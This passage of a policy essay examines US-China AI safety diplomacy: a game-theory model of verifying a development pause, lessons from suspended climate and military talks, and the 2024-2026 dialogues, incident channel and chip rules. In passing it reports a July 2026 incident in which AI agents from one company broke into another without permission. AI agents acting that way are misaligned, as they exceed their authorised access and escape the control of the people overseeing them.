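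| The leader would win 60% of the control at stake in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will do more to protect it. Gan also suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. Limiting the growth of compute would address the cause directly, and MIRI's draft would let its council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

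The last two rows of the table pose problems for both countries. China's efforts to catch up in chips would leave less time to respond to cheating, so an agreement between near equals would need better inspections from the start. But if Washington were likely to win most races, Beijing would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. Export controls could give America more time to respond and China less reason to agree. Gan's model treats these two effects separately, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

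The dates deserve little trust, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. He also assumes that the follower overtaking the leader's paused models is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake them, but the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, because it moves much faster once it restarts. Cheating is less of a threat if all that matters is who builds such AI first.

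Deterrence also depends on the assumption that a country would carry out its threat to resume racing if the other cheated, which matters more if the danger is great. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments used that figure in the game, a country that caught its rival cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting, so the threat would not be credible. After that, safety research would make racing less dangerous and the threat credible, but the pause would be worth keeping only until month 10.4.

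Inspections that are enough to deter cheating can still fail to stop it. When the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would cost about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country gains from pausing. A government that thinks one successful cheat could be fatal might well find the cheaper inspections inadequate.

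Gan's cost of inspection includes only resources, not the loss of security that concerned Coe and Vaynman. Suppose opening its data centres reduces each country's payoff by a further 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from pausing. The pause would then be worth keeping for about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the reduction were more than about 0.64, neither country would agree to start. Nobody knows the real figure, but it would presumably be smaller for a check on cables than for one that handles weights.

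### What verification does to the case for restraint

Checking whether China was keeping to a limit on large training runs is more feasible than many people who dismiss an agreement think. Counting chips and limiting their connections needs no new technology, and Gan's example suggests that even fairly modest inspections could make cheating not worth the risk. A country could therefore accept a limit on the most visible kind of frontier development without trusting its rival. It would need much more trust to accept limits on research done by a few people or on the use of existing models.

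But all of the stronger checks would change the rivalry. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to the data centres that give it its advantage, and China would have to reveal how many chips it has while Washington is still trying to limit the number. Each country could avoid this by relying on its own outside evaluators, but only if the other trusted their findings. Verification therefore makes restraint more feasible, but it also supports the restraint argument's main claim that serious protection cannot be separated from the competition over AI.

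The first steps would be much easier than the later ones. Bucknall and colleagues ranked verification among the easier subjects for rivals to research together, and Scher and Thiergart point out that many verification tools would also help a government regulate its own companies. Either country could start testing these tools in its own data centres without revealing anything to the other.

If the two governments wait, they would have to make larger concessions later. Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors can use greater access in place of technology, for example by reading the code when they cannot rely on a secure device. If the devices are not ready when the governments want an agreement, each will have to let the other see more. And if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find.

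## What safety talks have achieved while the rivalry continued

American and Chinese officials have talked on and off about the dangers of AI since May 2024, while both governments kept restricting trade and technology. This gives us a short record of how safety talks fare during a rivalry. The two sides are nowhere near negotiating inspections of each other's data centres.

Insulation means keeping cooperation on one matter going, and its terms unchanged, while disputes on other matters continue. Someone who calls the AI talks insulated might be making any of three claims:

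- *Survival*: the talks continue when the two governments quarrel about something else.
- *Separate terms*: neither government trades what it offers on safety for concessions elsewhere, such as lower tariffs or more chips.
- *Neutral content*: what the two governments agree on leaves their relative power as it was.

Talks that survive the rivalry may still depend on bargaining over other issues, or produce terms that favor one side. They might last for years because one side keeps offering trade concessions to get the other to attend. A cap on training compute might have nothing to do with tariffs and still hold back the United States far more than China. The shared-interest argument requires that talks survive and that their terms be separate from other disputes. If governments care about their relative position, it also requires that the terms favor neither side, and the restraint argument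 is mainly an objection to that claim.

### The climate talks of 2022

John Kerry, the US climate envoy, asked China to treat climate change separately from other disputes. It looked like an ideal subject for this, because warming harms both countries whoever emits the carbon. In September 2021 Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told him that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

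On 5 August 2022, days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended its climate talks with the United States. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, complained that this punished the world rather than the United States. The talks resumed after President Biden and President Xi met in Bali that November. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to support tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030.

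The climate talks therefore did not survive the rivalry without a break, though the break was short. In a loose sense, they were not kept on separate terms either. Beijing did not ask for a particular concession, but it suspended the talks as a penalty and restored them when relations improved. The interruption probably did little harm to the climate, because each country's emissions depend mostly on its own policies. Congress passed its largest climate law the same month the talks stopped, and China kept building wind and solar farms.

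The rest of China's list that day matters more for AI. Beijing cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact, including cooperation against drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and three sets of military talks. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023, and the two countries' regional commanders did not speak until September 2024.

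Beijing withheld the military contacts meant for emergencies for longer than it withheld climate talks. A channel for warnings about AI is more like the military contacts, because the two governments would most need it when trust between them was lowest.

Beijing may be more willing to use an AI channel than military hotlines. Chinese officials have long suspected that those hotlines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China, and they want the patrols to stop. A warning that an AI system had escaped would help China directly, so refusing the call to punish Washington could also hurt China.

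### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic in favour of chip controls, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors the same day.

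The meeting went ahead despite the tariffs, which is some evidence that safety talks can survive the rivalry. But it produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was president. The chip dispute was also part of the talks from the start.

Two months later, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Those talks were also about a danger to both countries, and the two sides had met only once.

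Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Within three weeks the United States had tightened its chip controls again and China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

That is a weak test, because a statement of this kind can survive without meetings, budget or staff. The United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022. China had not made the promise in public before Lima, but the statement did not require either country to change what it was doing.

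### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In a CNBC interview quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". That aim concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

Bessent also said he thought China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". He doubted there would be any discussions if China led, and said Washington would put American best practices and values into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, a limit that shrank the American lead would weaken China's reason to talk. His remarks could also discourage China from cooperating,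 since a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from them that the talks were a way for the leading country to write the rules.

The next steps came in September, as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) describes economic officials discussing a channel for AI concerns there. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues. The same people therefore deal with AI risk and bargain over tariffs. This makes it easy to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, though it doesn't prove that either side has done so.

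Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and late the next day the White House published their agreement. It establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), with the next exchange due by November. It also sets up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

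Beijing described the same agreement a little differently. In its account of the talks, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Chinese statement of 26 September used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names is harmless, but it suggests that the two sides had done little work on a common text.

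The vagueness about incidents is more serious. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether these would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, in which one American company's agents broke into another American company. If not, the channel would have carried nothing about the clearest case so far of AI agents acting outside human direction.

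Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, also wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had spent the month rejecting new guardrails.

Alongside the official talks, American and Chinese experts have kept up an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks about the dangers both countries face, as Ruwitch (2026) describes in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. These meetings are harder for either government to stop than official talks, and officials can ask the participants what the other side means.

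### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, a week before Trump left for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents.

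An exchange about testing could be useful, since the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and the two countries were still setting up the channel. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. He argued that they had to reconcile competition with responsibility, which is the shared-interest argument made by an official whose department also helps write chip controls.

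Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the foreign ministry's version, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), that version describes no specific safety mechanism.

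In the Chinese account, Xi praised cooperation against drugs, on returning illegal immigrants and against online fraud, and offered to deepen it on the basis of respect and reciprocity. AI comes next, followed directly by Taiwan, on which Xi said that the United States should do the right thing and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. China suspended cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants in August 2022 over Taiwan. AI safety is now part of the same package, so a dispute over Taiwan could disrupt it too.

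Trump gave a different impression at the APEC summit, where he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology almost completely good but said people had to watch it and be careful.

Trump was more accommodating after his talk with Xi. He told reporters that both leaders were very interested in AI but thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails. Asked what those would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few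 results* (2026) calls this a new move for him, and adds that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. By then he was under pressure at home after a run of technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director.

Trump's two positions can be reconciled, since he objects to rules written by many countries but accepts the idea of an arrangement between the two leading ones. Xi wants both kinds of agreement, and in July he called for shared international rules and technical standards. This difference could become an obstacle, because a deal that excludes other countries is awkward for China, which presents itself as the champion of wider access to AI.

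### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

Bessent described the most specific result of Shenzhen on CNBC on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement because it had "nothing to do with competition".

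If Bessent is right, this goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. Haste is unlikely to explain the omission, because Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a written declaration on nuclear risks the same day. The Czech site Volny points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that AI should stay under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems.

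It is also unclear what the two presidents would have promised. Volny asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Bessent's claim that human control has nothing to do with competition is true only if the commitment is vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries and gain an advantage by acting first. A rule that a person must confirm each strike would slow an army that planned to fight this way and so affect the military balance, while a rule that a general must approve the campaign would not slow any army. Neither president has had to choose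 between these rules, which is probably why both could agree.

The understanding has limited bearing on loss of control. It would stop commanders from deliberately handing decisions to machines, but the agents in the July attack acted without permission.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The White House had said that the dialogue's next exchange would take place by November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents discussed AI there. If that conversation was the exchange, the governments met their deadline. But the exchange may have been meant as a working session where officials would compare testing methods, and there is no clear sign that one took place. Published accounts of Shenzhen cover what the leaders said about AI, and neither government has described a separate meeting of officials.

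The difference matters because the useful work on a warning channel consists of dull decisions about who answers the line at night, what a first message contains and which incidents qualify. Presidents who have not discussed how to define a minimal guardrail are unlikely to have settled these questions.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In the run-up to the summit, three American government bodies jointly warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with US sanctions or export controls, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards, Sky News Arabia (2026) reports.

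### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on advanced chips. Earlier export controls had not stopped Chinese developers from renting time on the best chips in data centres in other countries. The new rules restrict this remote access, as Amodei had asked in September in a plan that he presented as making AI safer.

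Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Even so, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi then asked for closer coordination on AI safety.

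The best evidence on record that safety talks can survive the rivalry comes from the week of the summit, when Washington issued new rules that directly concerned AI and cut off more of China's compute. Bessent, whose department had helped draft the rules, sat beside Trump in the meeting as the official in charge of the AI dialogue. Beijing could have refused to discuss AI safety in response, but it did not.

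Some evidence also suggests that the two governments kept safety talks separate from chip restrictions. Xi's published remarks did not make the talks conditional on chips, and Washington did not, at least in public, soften its chip rules to get a better reception. This evidence is thin, because governments seldom announce such bargains and outsiders do not know what Bessent and He Lifeng discussed in private.

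But Beijing's reasons for carrying on had little to do with AI safety. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions in the US administration and regard Trump as their best hope of preventing more. She also says China needs to stop a spiral of export controls. On this account, Xi protected the whole relationship, including trade, minerals and drugs, and the AI talks continued as part of it.

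That is weaker than insulation, which would mean that AI talks continued while other cooperation broke down. Nothing between 2024 and 2026 clearly fits that description. When the general relationship was bad in the summer of 2024, there was no second round after Geneva, and China walked out of the arms control talks. When the relationship improved in 2026, AI returned to the agenda. AI talks seem to have depended on the wider relationship, as in Wang Yi's image of the desert, more than they stood apart from it, as in Kerry's image of the oasis.

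### What the two governments have and have not agreed

| Subject | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Written commitment by both presidents, November 2024 | Any way to check it |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Agreement in September 2026 to set up a channel | A definition of an incident, the contents of a warning, confirmation that the channel works |
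| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's statement that both sides expect it | A published plan or a reported exchange |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account of a conversation in November 2026 | A written text, Chinese confirmation, definitions |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's announcement in November 2026 | Contents and a timetable |
| Any limit on frontier development | Nothing | Everything, including a proposal from either government |

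Every existing item in the table is a warning, an exchange of practices or a statement about human control. These require giving up almost no capability, so their content has stayed neutral throughout. The only measure that changed the balance of compute in November 2026 was the chip rule, which Washington imposed alone.

### Whether insulation works or nothing has tested it

Optimists can point to how much the talks have grown. In 2024 the two governments held one meeting and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026 their presidents discussed AI at three summits, agreed to set up a way of warning each other and began to use the word "guardrails" together. Trump publicly rejected guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November, in the same week as a new chip rule.

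George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Michelle Ng that both sides may want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade rather than AI or chips, because results can build trust. The same reasoning applies within AI. Officials who have exchanged a few warnings will know one another, and a government that has received an honest report about an embarrassing accident has some reason to believe the next report.

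The Cold War offers some support. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which people have compared with the AI channel. Weeks later they agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test, but they did not agree to limit the number of long-range missiles until 1972. If the US and China also took nine years to get from a channel to limits, that would be far too slow for the dangers Amodei expects within a year.

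Sceptics think the talks lasted because they covered nothing contested. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, thinks Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while America keeps its technological advantage. He has a point, since Bessent said as much in May. China's plans for its own chips suggest that it does not intend to accept this arrangement permanently.

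The two readings match on what has happened so far but differ on what would happen if one government proposed a cap on training compute or a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next. Neither government has proposed either measure. The sceptics are right that the record contains no evidence that the two countries could agree on such a limit and keep it through a quarrel, but there is also none that they could not.

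The sceptics' objection matters less for warnings, though, because these can be useful even if the rivalry continues unchanged. The more pressing worry is whether the channel would survive a serious crisis. There is little evidence on this because relations were good in 2026, when both presidents wanted a trade truce and made an effort to get along. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The arrangement depends on the two of them, and Trump has two years left in office.

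The safety talks will soon face harder tests. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of some of its limits on mineral exports ends the same month. A new Congress also takes office in January, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats are signalling strongly that they will press for stricter controls on high-end AI chips. If China responds by restricting mineral exports and officials are still exchanging notes about AI incidents in the spring, the exchange will have passed a test that the climate talks failed. No one has yet decided what counts as an incident, and it would help to settle that by then.
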